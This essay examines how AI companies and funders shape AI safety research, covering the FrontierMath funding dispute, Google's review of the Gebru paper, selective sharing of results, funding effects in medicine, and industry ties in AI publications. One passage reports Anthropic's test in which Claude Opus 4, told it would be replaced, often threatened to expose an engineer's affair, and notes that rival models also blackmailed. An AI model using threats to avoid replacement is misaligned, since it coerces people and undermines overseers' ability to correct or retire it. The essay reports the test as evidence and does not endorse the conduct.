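Outside researchers often can't study a model unless the company gives them access, so the company can decide which version they test, for how long, and whether they may come back. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have improved its score on a public benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) by submitting a specially tuned version that differed from the one it released. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. An honest tester could measure such a variant accurately and still mislead people about the product they will use.

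A sponsor can also gain access to the research it funds, as the FrontierMath dispute shows. The research group Epoch AI introduced this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

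Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some of them to check the results independently.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and published a score of about 10%. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had tuned this version for speed and everyday use. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch was willing to publish a lower score for its sponsor's model. But for weeks, readers of the original benchmark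 did not know that OpenAI, whose models it would rank, had paid for it. Mathematicians who might have refused to help OpenAI also had no chance to decline.

### Approving publication

Employers often review their researchers' papers before publication, partly to protect trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a further review for "sensitive topics", asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or political affiliation. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) reports that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a study of content recommendation shortly before publication asked for "a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from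 the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

Later that year Google fell out with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, over a paper she had written with others inside and outside the company. The paper was about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft, which warned that the models use a lot of energy, learn from more text than anyone can check, draw effort away from other kinds of research, and make it easy to fool people.

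Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that her manager's manager had ordered her to retract the paper, and that she could hear the objections only when her own manager read them to her from a confidential document. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that the authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. According to Dean, Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met conditions that included naming everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. The paper may not have been the only cause of her departure, because Google also reportedly objected to her email, which criticised its treatment of women and Black employees as well as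 its handling of the paper.

Parts of the record seem to conflict with Dean's criticisms of the paper. MIT Technology Review found that the draft cited 128 works and mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature review. Dean could still have been right that the paper left out important work, but the conference's own reviewers could have judged that without Google's help.

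The paper came out in 2021 (Language Log, *Stochastic parrots*) with four names on it, although MIT Technology Review had counted six collaborators. Google could not stop Emily Bender, a co-author, from publishing it, because she was a tenured professor at the University of Washington. If every author had worked for Google, the public might never have been able to read the paper and compare it with Dean's description.

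In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing evidence of economic harm from AI. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research. He described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

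OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover the uses, benefits and social effects of AI. According to WIRED, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should act as a responsible leader and take "agency for outcomes". A company can reasonably want to offer solutions along with bad news, but if OpenAI holds back the bad news until it has a solution, the public learns about job losses when it suits the company. The evidence here is weaker than in Google's case because outsiders have no disputed paper to read. They have only conflicting accounts from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the answer, and from people who left or would not give their names.

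### Publicising favourable work

A company that controls none of the research can still choose which results to advertise. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, and it works because honest studies sometimes support the wrong conclusion by chance.

Suppose a company sells a product that is known to work 50% of the time, and a new rival works 55% of the time, though nobody knows that yet. Independent scientists each test the rival ten times. Even if they make no mistakes, about 26% of their studies will show fewer than five successes, making the rival look worse than the old product. In those studies, the rival succeeds only 35% of the time on average. The company can mislead its audience by advertising only those studies, even though every number in them is accurate.

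Now suppose that 20 such studies exist, with 110 successes in 200 trials. Five of them went badly for the rival, with 18 successes in 50 trials. An official at first thinks the rival's true success rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45%. Each success multiplies the odds that it is 55% by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

| What the official sees | Confidence that the rival is better |
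|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 98% |
| The company's five favourite studies | 6% |
| Those five, plus four typical studies from the scientists | 12% |
| Those five, plus all 20 from the scientists | 77% |

In the last row, the official counts five studies twice, once from the scientists and once from the company, and still reaches the right conclusion. Hearing from more scientists is a good defence, though it takes time that few officials have.

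Larger studies help too, because fewer of them give the wrong result. With 100 trials each, about 13% of studies will show fewer than 50 successes, and even in those the rival's success rate averages about 47%. With 1,000 trials each, fewer than one study in a thousand will show a success rate below 50%.

Weatherall and colleagues ran simulations with the same basic structure, except that scientists also learned from one another and officials started sceptical of the better product. In many simulations, all the scientists reached the truth while the officials became almost certain of the opposite. Adding scientists did not generally help officials who kept listening to the same number of them, because the extra studies gave the company more unlucky results to advertise. A long scientific debate could help the company for the same reason.

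They also simulated a company that runs its own trials and publishes only the results it likes. Its best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. It could split 1,000 trials of the rival into single-trial studies and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. Anyone who saw only those would think the rival never worked. But advertising other people's unlucky results was often more effective, cheaper and less risky. Even a well-meaning journalist could help the company by reporting one study from each side, which slowed the officials' progress towards the truth but did not reverse it.

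These simulations show that selective sharing can work, but they don't measure how often companies do it. The simulated officials also take each result at face value. A sensible official would discount studies from a company with a stake in the outcome, but Weatherall and colleagues warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources leave people permanently divided.

An AI company can cheaply run dozens of automated tests on a new model and then choose which scores to put in its announcement. A policymaker who reads only the announcement is in the same position as the official with five studies. Companies also benefit from their scientific reputation. A governance researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that people trust AI companies' evidence because they think the companies have the best scientists, even though the companies have a business reason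 to make their models look robust.

### Offering jobs

Bender told MIT Technology Review that many leading experts in AI ethics work for large technology companies because that is where the money is. She thought this had helped the field in many ways but had given it the wrong incentives. As a tenured professor, she could speak under her own name, but she asked the magazine not to name her co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions.

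The hope of a job can influence researchers. A doctoral student who wants to work at a frontier AI company has a reason to avoid a thesis that would embarrass the company, even if nobody there has heard of the student. This hope can last for much of a career, while a grant ends after a year or two. Its influence is very hard to detect, since the student may sincerely find another topic more interesting.

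Hiring can bias a field without changing any researcher's behaviour. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a researcher with more resources runs more trials and trains more newcomers. A company that hires researchers whose methods suit its interests, and gives them computers and assistants, would have the same effect as a drug company that pays for extra trials.

Moves in the other direction can weaken this influence. Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, according to Gizmodo. He could therefore complain about his employer and still work in the field. Researchers can be more independent when several organisations would hire them, provided those organisations do not all depend on the same companies or donors.

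### When companies publish bad news

AI companies do publish results that embarrass them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test that gave its Claude Opus 4 model a fictional job and told it that an engineer was about to replace it. The model often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair, and in one version of the test it did so 84% of the time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

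These cases show that companies don't bury everything harmful. They also count against the simplest version of the tobacco comparison, since cigarette makers did not volunteer such findings about cigarettes. Funded researchers can also produce evidence against a sponsor's product. Many who had taken drug companies' money played leading roles in the trial that showed the heart drugs were deadly.

But some bad news hurts a company less than other bad news. A month after its report on Claude, Anthropic published tests in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and other rivals also resorted to blackmail, often at similar rates. A fault that all the models share gives customers little reason to switch. OpenAI released its estimate along with evidence that a newer model handled such conversations better. Both publications were useful to the public, but neither shows that the company behind it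 would disclose a serious fault that was unique to its product and that it did not know how to fix.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of a company's findings went unpublished. A company that publishes 10 of its 12 unfavorable findings looks the same to them as one that publishes 10 of 100. To tell the two apart, they would need a list of the studies each company began, including those it stopped or never published.

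## Does industry money change what studies find?

In medicine, studies funded by a product's maker favour the product more often than other studies do. Researchers call this the *funding effect*. Nobody seems to have measured it in AI safety research. Studies of technology research have mostly measured researchers' ties to companies, the attention their work gets and the topics they choose. A field could have many ties to companies without any biased findings, so these measurements alone cannot show whether industry money changes what studies find.

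### The funding effect in medicine

Most reports of clinical trials name their funders, and many trials are designed to answer the same question about the same kind of treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that analysts can therefore cleanly divide the trials by funder and compare the outcomes. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that had made such comparisons, spanning more than 8,000 trials. It reports most of its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that company-sponsored studies had such results 1.27 times as often as other studies.

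| Outcome compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. The evidence on harms is too limited to draw a conclusion from. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate in quality and the evidence on studies' conclusions as low.

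The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a sponsor can also choose a weak comparison for its drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs or with a different dose of the same one. Doctors can't learn from such a trial, even a flawless one, whether a rival's drug works better. The last row of the table shows that sponsored studies also more often had conclusions that did not match their results.

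Some of the gap may not be due to bias. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only after early tests look promising, while a public agency may test an old, cheap drug that is unlikely to work. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if all results were reported accurately. The review cannot separate this effect from bias. It also could not combine the 19 papers that compared the size of drugs' effects, so it shows how often sponsored studies favour the product but not how much they exaggerate its effects. Its search for papers ended in 2015.

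The effect also varies between fields. Of 11 studies that looked for it in surgery, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so poor sampling may explain some of the disagreement.

Research on drinks shows a much larger gap. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. In the drug example, the rise from 50% to 64% less than doubles the odds. Of the 35 experimental studies of drinks, industry alone had funded 16, and none of those had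 an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven would fall among those 19 is less than 1%.

A high rate of industry ties among papers on one side of a dispute is weaker evidence when the rate on the other side is unknown. In October 2026, The Examination's *Nine in ten research papers disputing definition of ultraprocessed foods* reported on a study of papers that criticise NOVA, a system that classifies foods by how processed they are. In 91% of them, at least one author had financial ties to the food industry. The article gives no figure for papers that defend NOVA. The 91% would be striking if that figure were 30%, but would mean very little if it were 85%. People who count AI researchers' company ties need a comparison group too.

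### Ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is unusually careful for a study of technology research. The researchers examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and four of their sister journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from one of them, or published with its employees. They used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a separate source.

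They counted only *disclosable ties*, those recent enough that the journal requires authors to declare them. The limit is three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science. By this measure, 49% of the articles had at least one tied author. Readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases, through an author's listed employer, a competing-interest statement or the acknowledgements. In 227 articles the authors declared no competing interests, but 42% of those articles had disclosable ties. Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record.

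The 49% includes some weak ties. Past collaboration was the most common kind, so an article about Twitter counts as tied if even one of its authors had recently published with a Microsoft researcher. Only 21% of the authors had a disclosable tie, but if each author had a 21% chance of having one, about half of three-person teams would include someone with a tie. Company support was also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration.

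Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless call their count conservative, with good reason. They compared public records with the CVs of the academics who edited the articles, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting work often leave no public record. The share of tied articles can't be undercounted by the same factor, though. A few people receive most of the support, so many of the hidden ties probably belong to authors whom the search had already caught.

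Ties were also common among editors and reviewers. Of the 167 articles with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a disclosable tie, and none of the published articles mentioned it. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who allowed the journals to name them also had ties. If anonymous reviewers are similar, about 80% of all the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate is less certain than the 49%, because reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual. Outsiders also can't check the individual ties, because the team withheld its data to protect people's privacy.

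### Attention, topics and one disputed threshold

On average, the tied articles received about twice as much attention as the others. Other researchers cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, news stories, social media posts and Wikipedia. Whatever the reason, the 49% understates how likely a legislator who reads about social media research is to come across work by people with company ties.

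Industry ties were also more common in some topics than in others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 articles into five groups according to which earlier works they cited. In mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. They were more common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms. Research sponsored by the food industry has a similar pattern. In one sample of these projects, 40% concerned a lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

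The companies may have drawn researchers away from studying platforms, or they may have supported people who already preferred to study users. Court documents released in October 2026 suggest that Meta at least wanted to draw researchers away from platforms. Cailin O'Connor, who worked on the social media study, summarises them in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*. Meta planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences on a review of social media and young people's mental health, and hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, it would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". The documents show what Meta wanted from one review but don't establish that it caused the gap in the 295 articles.

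O'Connor also reports that academics who work with technology companies have called her team's research polemical, objected to the comparison with tobacco and vouched for their friends at Meta. Those friends may well be good researchers, but the study counted industry ties and research topics, and an honest researcher can have such ties.

None of these figures measures what the articles concluded. An earlier essay, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), comes closer by comparing the statistical standards in several studies by Meta's researchers and their collaborators. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any p-value below 0.1, meaning that a result at least as strong as the observed one would occur less than 10% of the time if there were no effect. In studies of possible harm to the 2020 American election,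 the research teams used a stricter standard and corrected for the large number of effects they were testing.

In one of the election studies, withdrawing from the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.076, and the team treated the result as not significant. By the standard used for well-being, the corrected result would still have counted as an effect. The strict standard is probably better, since anyone who tests enough effects will find some by luck. But a company might apply it to harms and not to benefits. A few examples picked by critics can't show how often that happens.

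### Ties in AI research

Companies fund more AI research than they used to. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who had funded each one. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. They suspect the share fell because companies had begun publishing on their own websites instead of at conferences.

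The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. These medians are a better comparison than the study's leading result, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h5-index was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding, so a company-funded paper needed fewer citations to count as high-impact.

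The study also calls company-funded research insular, because such papers cite other company-funded research about 2 percentage points more than the average for all three groups. But the tendency to cite one's own group is stronger among papers with other funding and papers with no funding, so this is a poor reason to single out the companies.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead of their funders. Of 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced chatbots, 27.65% had at least one author from a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Only about one in ten of these papers came entirely from company authors. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 11% of language papers, a lower figure probably in part because employees seldom acknowledge their salary as funding. Bosten and Kleinberg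 count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest but take no position on whether it biases the research.

In an older and smaller study, Abdalla and Abdalla, whose comparison with the tobacco industry came up earlier, searched the web pages and CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 had. Including past jobs and funding during graduate school raised that number to 32 of 33.

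The 97% figure excludes 16 ethics researchers about whom Abdalla and Abdalla lacked enough information. If none of the 16 had a tie, the share would still be 65%. Excluding them matters because a single line about a Google award is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a full CV. The study also counted ties from any point in a career, so an internship 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla also searched Nature and Science and found 17 opinion pieces on the social effects of AI, 10 of which had at least one author with past or current financial ties to one of the companies.

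Readers of AI papers have often had no way to learn about such ties. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found conflict-of-interest statements in three of 10,772 papers from three big conferences between 2015 and 2019, although 15% to 20% of the papers written only by academics had acknowledgements that thanked a company. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, began to require financial disclosures in 2020. The problem extends to writing on AI governance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that an article on how to base AI policy on evidence did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research.

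Hagendorff and Meding also checked how often papers used terms such as "fairness", "privacy" and "AI safety". The rate for company papers was only about 3 percentage points lower than for academic papers. Company researchers evidently don't avoid these subjects, though counting words can't show what they wrote about them.

### Talent and access

Companies like to fund and hire researchers who are already successful, and this alone could produce many of the patterns above. In the social media study, researchers with three or more articles in the leading journals were likely to have a disclosable tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these researchers' success attracted the companies or company data helped make them successful.

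Talent could explain much of the extra attention, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that articles by star researchers average 100 citations, articles by everyone else average 40, and company money has no effect on either. If stars write 80% of the tied articles and 20% of the independent ones, tied articles will average 88 citations and independent ones 52, a difference of about 70% that comes entirely from who wrote them.

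Access is harder to deal with, because some research is impossible without a company's help. A university can usually buy a drug and run its own trial, but only Meta can change what millions of people see on Facebook and record how they respond. A study like that may have no independent version to compare it with.

In AI, even researchers who take no company money often depend on models that companies make. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language technology. Of the 50 papers whose authors all came from universities or government institutes, 43 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning a model already trained on large amounts of text. Companies made nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues stress that this does not prove corporate capture, since it could equally be a useful collaboration.

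This dependence makes tied and independent AI research harder to compare. If the independent papers also reflect the companies' choices, the difference between the two groups will understate the companies' influence. Better access could also make tied researchers more accurate. A team inside OpenAI might rate a model as safer than outsiders do because it can see safeguards that they can't, or as more dangerous because it has read records of undisclosed failures. The two groups would then reach different conclusions because the tied researchers knew more.

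### The missing test

The studies described so far measured the following:

| Study | Research examined | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Drugs and medical devices | Results and conclusions |
| Katan | Milk, soft drinks and juice | Conclusions |
| The Examination | Criticism of a food classification | Ties |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media | Ties, attention and topics |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI | Ties, attention and fields cited |
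| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language technology | Ties |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science faculty and AI ethics | Ties |
| Hagendorff and Meding | Machine learning | Ties, attention and topics |
| Aitken and colleagues | Language technology | Ties and reliance on company models |

No published study seems to have compared the conclusions of industry-funded and independent AI safety papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the topics of 1,178 safety papers from companies and universities, but not their conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that others could use their data to check whether authors with company ties present their findings differently.

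Until somebody measures the funding effect in AI safety, evidence from medicine supports only a rough guess about its size. The effect could be larger in AI safety, because a company can repeat a cheap automated test many times in private and disclosure rules are weaker. It could also be smaller, because anyone can rerun many of the tests on a public model. AI companies, unlike drug companies, also don't all prefer the same answer.

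A good test would therefore check whether papers favour a particular company. It could compare how a company's model or safety method is judged by people with ties to that company, people with ties to a rival and people with neither. Suppose that researchers with ties to Anthropic judge its models safe in 60% of papers and OpenAI's models safe in 45%, while researchers with ties to OpenAI do the reverse. Talent would not easily explain this, because both groups could be equally good. A real difference between the models would not explain it either, because both groups judged the same ones. Better access to the sponsor's own models might still explain it, so the test should also compare papers by researchers who had the same access.

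The analysts would need to search CVs and grant lists for ties, because the public record revealed so little about the editors of social media research. They should count grants from industry-adjacent funders such as Coefficient Giving separately, since these might push researchers in a different direction from company money. As in the medical studies, readers who haven't been told who wrote or funded a paper should score its results and conclusions separately, to catch conclusions that go beyond the results.

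If half of the independent papers favour the company and the effect is as large as the 1.27 found in medicine, the test would need about 210 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 1,178 safety papers might be enough, but many probably don't evaluate any company's product.

Following the same researchers over time would help to show how the effect arises. Bosten and Kleinberg propose comparing people's work before and after they join a company, and the same could be done with grants. If researchers become more favourable to a company after it pays them, the money or the access has probably changed their judgement. If they are more favourable than other researchers but were equally so before it paid them, the company has probably picked people who already agreed with it, as the drug companies did with Joel Morganroth.

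Neither method can count unpublished studies. A funding programme with more good applicants than money could solve this by drawing lots to decide which projects a company pays for and which a government pays for. The researchers in the two groups would be similar on average in talent and opinions, and the programme would have a list of every project from the start, including those that never led to a paper.

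## Who decides which AI risks get studied?

Researchers can report every result honestly and still leave important questions unstudied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the source of the 1,178 safety papers mentioned above, is the closest thing to a census of what AI safety researchers work on. Ilan Strauss and colleagues picked those papers out of 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

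Strauss and colleagues used a language model from OpenAI, one of the companies under study, to help decide which papers concerned safety or reliability and to sort those papers into eight classes. Company research increasingly concentrated on two of these classes, testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work concerns models before their release. Companies largely left research on ethics and bias to universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to block harmful output once a product is on sale.

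The team also searched titles and abstracts for keywords from eight high-stakes areas, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of companies' generative AI papers and 6% of universities' matched, though most of the papers searched have nothing to do with safety. The keywords are also crude. A paper about picking stocks with AI would count if its abstract contained the word "financial", while a paper about teenagers who fall in love with chatbots might not count unless it used a word like "addictive". The figures are more useful for comparing companies with universities than for measuring how much either neglects these areas.

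### Universities have a similar gap

If the profit motive alone explained the gap, universities, which don't sell chatbots, should have a much smaller one. The similar totals therefore weaken the charge against the companies. But the totals conceal some differences, which appear when the study's counts are converted into papers per 1,000:

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
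|---|---|---|
| Errors, such as invented facts and faulty code | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Company researchers wrote about errors twice as often as university researchers did, and about misinformation a third as often. Invented facts annoy a company's paying customers, while convincing propaganda written by a model mostly harms other people. Without the papers on errors, the company total would be about 3% and the university total a little over 5%. Some rows depend on very few papers, such as the one on persuasion, flattery and addiction, which includes only six from companies and 16 from universities.

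University research is also a poor basis for comparison, because what universities study depends partly on what companies let them see. Anyone can ask a public model to write propaganda and examine the result, but testing whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it may take months of records from real users, which only the company has. That would explain why universities are far ahead on misinformation but not on persuasion and addiction. If so, the companies are partly responsible for the gap in university research too.

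Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on ideas as well as money. They argue that concern about *existential risk*, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, spread from the companies to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Their paper counts can't confirm this, because the counts would look much the same whether ideas, money or lack of data had caused the gap. They propose access to companies' records as a remedy, which is close to the purpose of the AI Disclosures Project, where they work and which three foundations support. That is a reason for others to check the counts, which they could do because most of the data are open.

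### How foundations choose the questions

A foundation can set a research agenda by publishing a call for proposals that lists topics. Researchers whose ideas are on the list apply, and others rewrite their ideas to fit or look for money elsewhere. Other money can be hard to find when one funder provides more than half of a field's funding, as Coefficient Giving may do in AI safety.

Training programmes work more slowly, by teaching newcomers which problems matter. Some of those newcomers later teach others or advise governments. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient has funded, places fellows in government offices and think tanks in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Some fellows have worked on policies that matter to Horizon's donors. A new institute has the most lasting effect,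 because it creates careers in a single line of research and has to keep raising money for it.

A foundation can properly favor research that serves its goal, and one that funded every kind of AI research equally would achieve very little. But people outside the foundation have no say in what that goal is.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, applied the same method to journalism on a larger scale, promising newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants from this pledge were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast made with the American broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. According to Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026), Tarbell had given out only about $400,000 in the previous four years.

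Tarbell says it has one firewall between its donors and its work, and another between itself and the newsrooms it pays. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, one of the hosts of *Machine Gods*, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with his co-host's publication, Platformer.

These safeguards protect what journalists write about a subject, but Tarbell still picks the subjects. Roush's (2026) *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* summarises its call for applications, which gives priority to topics such as frontier AI companies, lobbying, AI policy, accidents, China and jobs. Several of these could produce stories that Anthropic and its investors would hate. However, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, nearly all of it from two donors: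 89% from Coefficient and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Both Tallinn and Coefficient's main donor invested early in Anthropic. An editor who offended them would be safe from interference, but Tarbell might have less money to offer the next year.

Tarbell also trains reporters in a one-year fellowship, with three months of instruction and nine months in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI, many of whom presumably write about the same things. The topics it lists are mostly harms that people already complain about, such as deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and data centres' use of energy. They give little support to the idea that donors' money keeps public attention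 on the end of the world.

One of these fellows, at NBC News, reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, which partly funds Tarbell. NBC disclosed this connection, so readers could judge how much it mattered. Transformer, which makes a similar disclosure about Coefficient, is a Tarbell project, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*.

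AI companies pay newsrooms too. In September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for local news, half of it in credits for OpenAI's products (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). A local paper could therefore get help using AI from a company that sells it, and help investigating AI from donors who fear the technology and own part of the industry.

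### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that research on existential risk suits AI companies because warning that a product might end the world advertises how powerful it is. They also say that people who worry about a future catastrophe may pay less attention to the harm that products do today. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The Washington Post quoted critics who thought that believers in existential risk obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. *Big bang, low bar* quotes both pieces to argue against them.

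In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third, they answered all three questions.

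The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The warnings did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

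In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. An attempt to reproduce the effect in the larger third experiment found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably due to chance.

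So there is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, though years of such headlines might have a larger effect. The experiments also can't show whether concern about extinction takes money from other research. People can worry about two dangers at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. To find out, someone would have to follow grants and careers over time and see whether work on present harms shrank where work on catastrophe grew. Work on present harms could also grow, if alarm about AI brings in donors who would otherwise have given to something else.

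Hoes and Gilardi's results partly support the critics' argument about advertising, because people who read the warnings came away thinking AI was more capable of terrible things. This doesn't show that the warnings lead anyone to buy a subscription or shares.

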